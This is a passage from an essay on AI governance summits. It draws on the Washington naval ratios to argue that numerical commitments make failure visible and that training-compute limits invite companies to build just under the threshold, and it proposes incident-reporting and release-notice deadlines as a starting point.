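Numbers also make failure more public. Japan could point to the ratio as an insult and walk out over it, whereas a government is unlikely to walk out over a general principle such as "trust". Numbers make meetings less comfortable but more useful, because a government that rejects 60 per cent and asks for 70 has revealed what it wants.

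Negotiators could also choose the wrong number. The Washington limit on cruisers encouraged navies to build cruisers of exactly the maximum size. The most obvious number for AI is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in basic arithmetical operations, or FLOP. Velasco and colleagues mention it, with a question mark, as a possible test for membership of the first track. If governments limited training computation, companies would have a strong reason to train models just below the limit and improve them in other ways, such as by letting them reason for longer before they answer.

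The summits could start with numerical deadlines rather than limits. For example, governments could agree to report every serious incident within 72 hours, or to give ten days' notice before a company releases a new frontier model. A government that missed a deadline would have to explain why at the next summit. No country would have to accept a smaller share of anything, so the agreement would avoid the kind of ratio that Admiral Katō resented.
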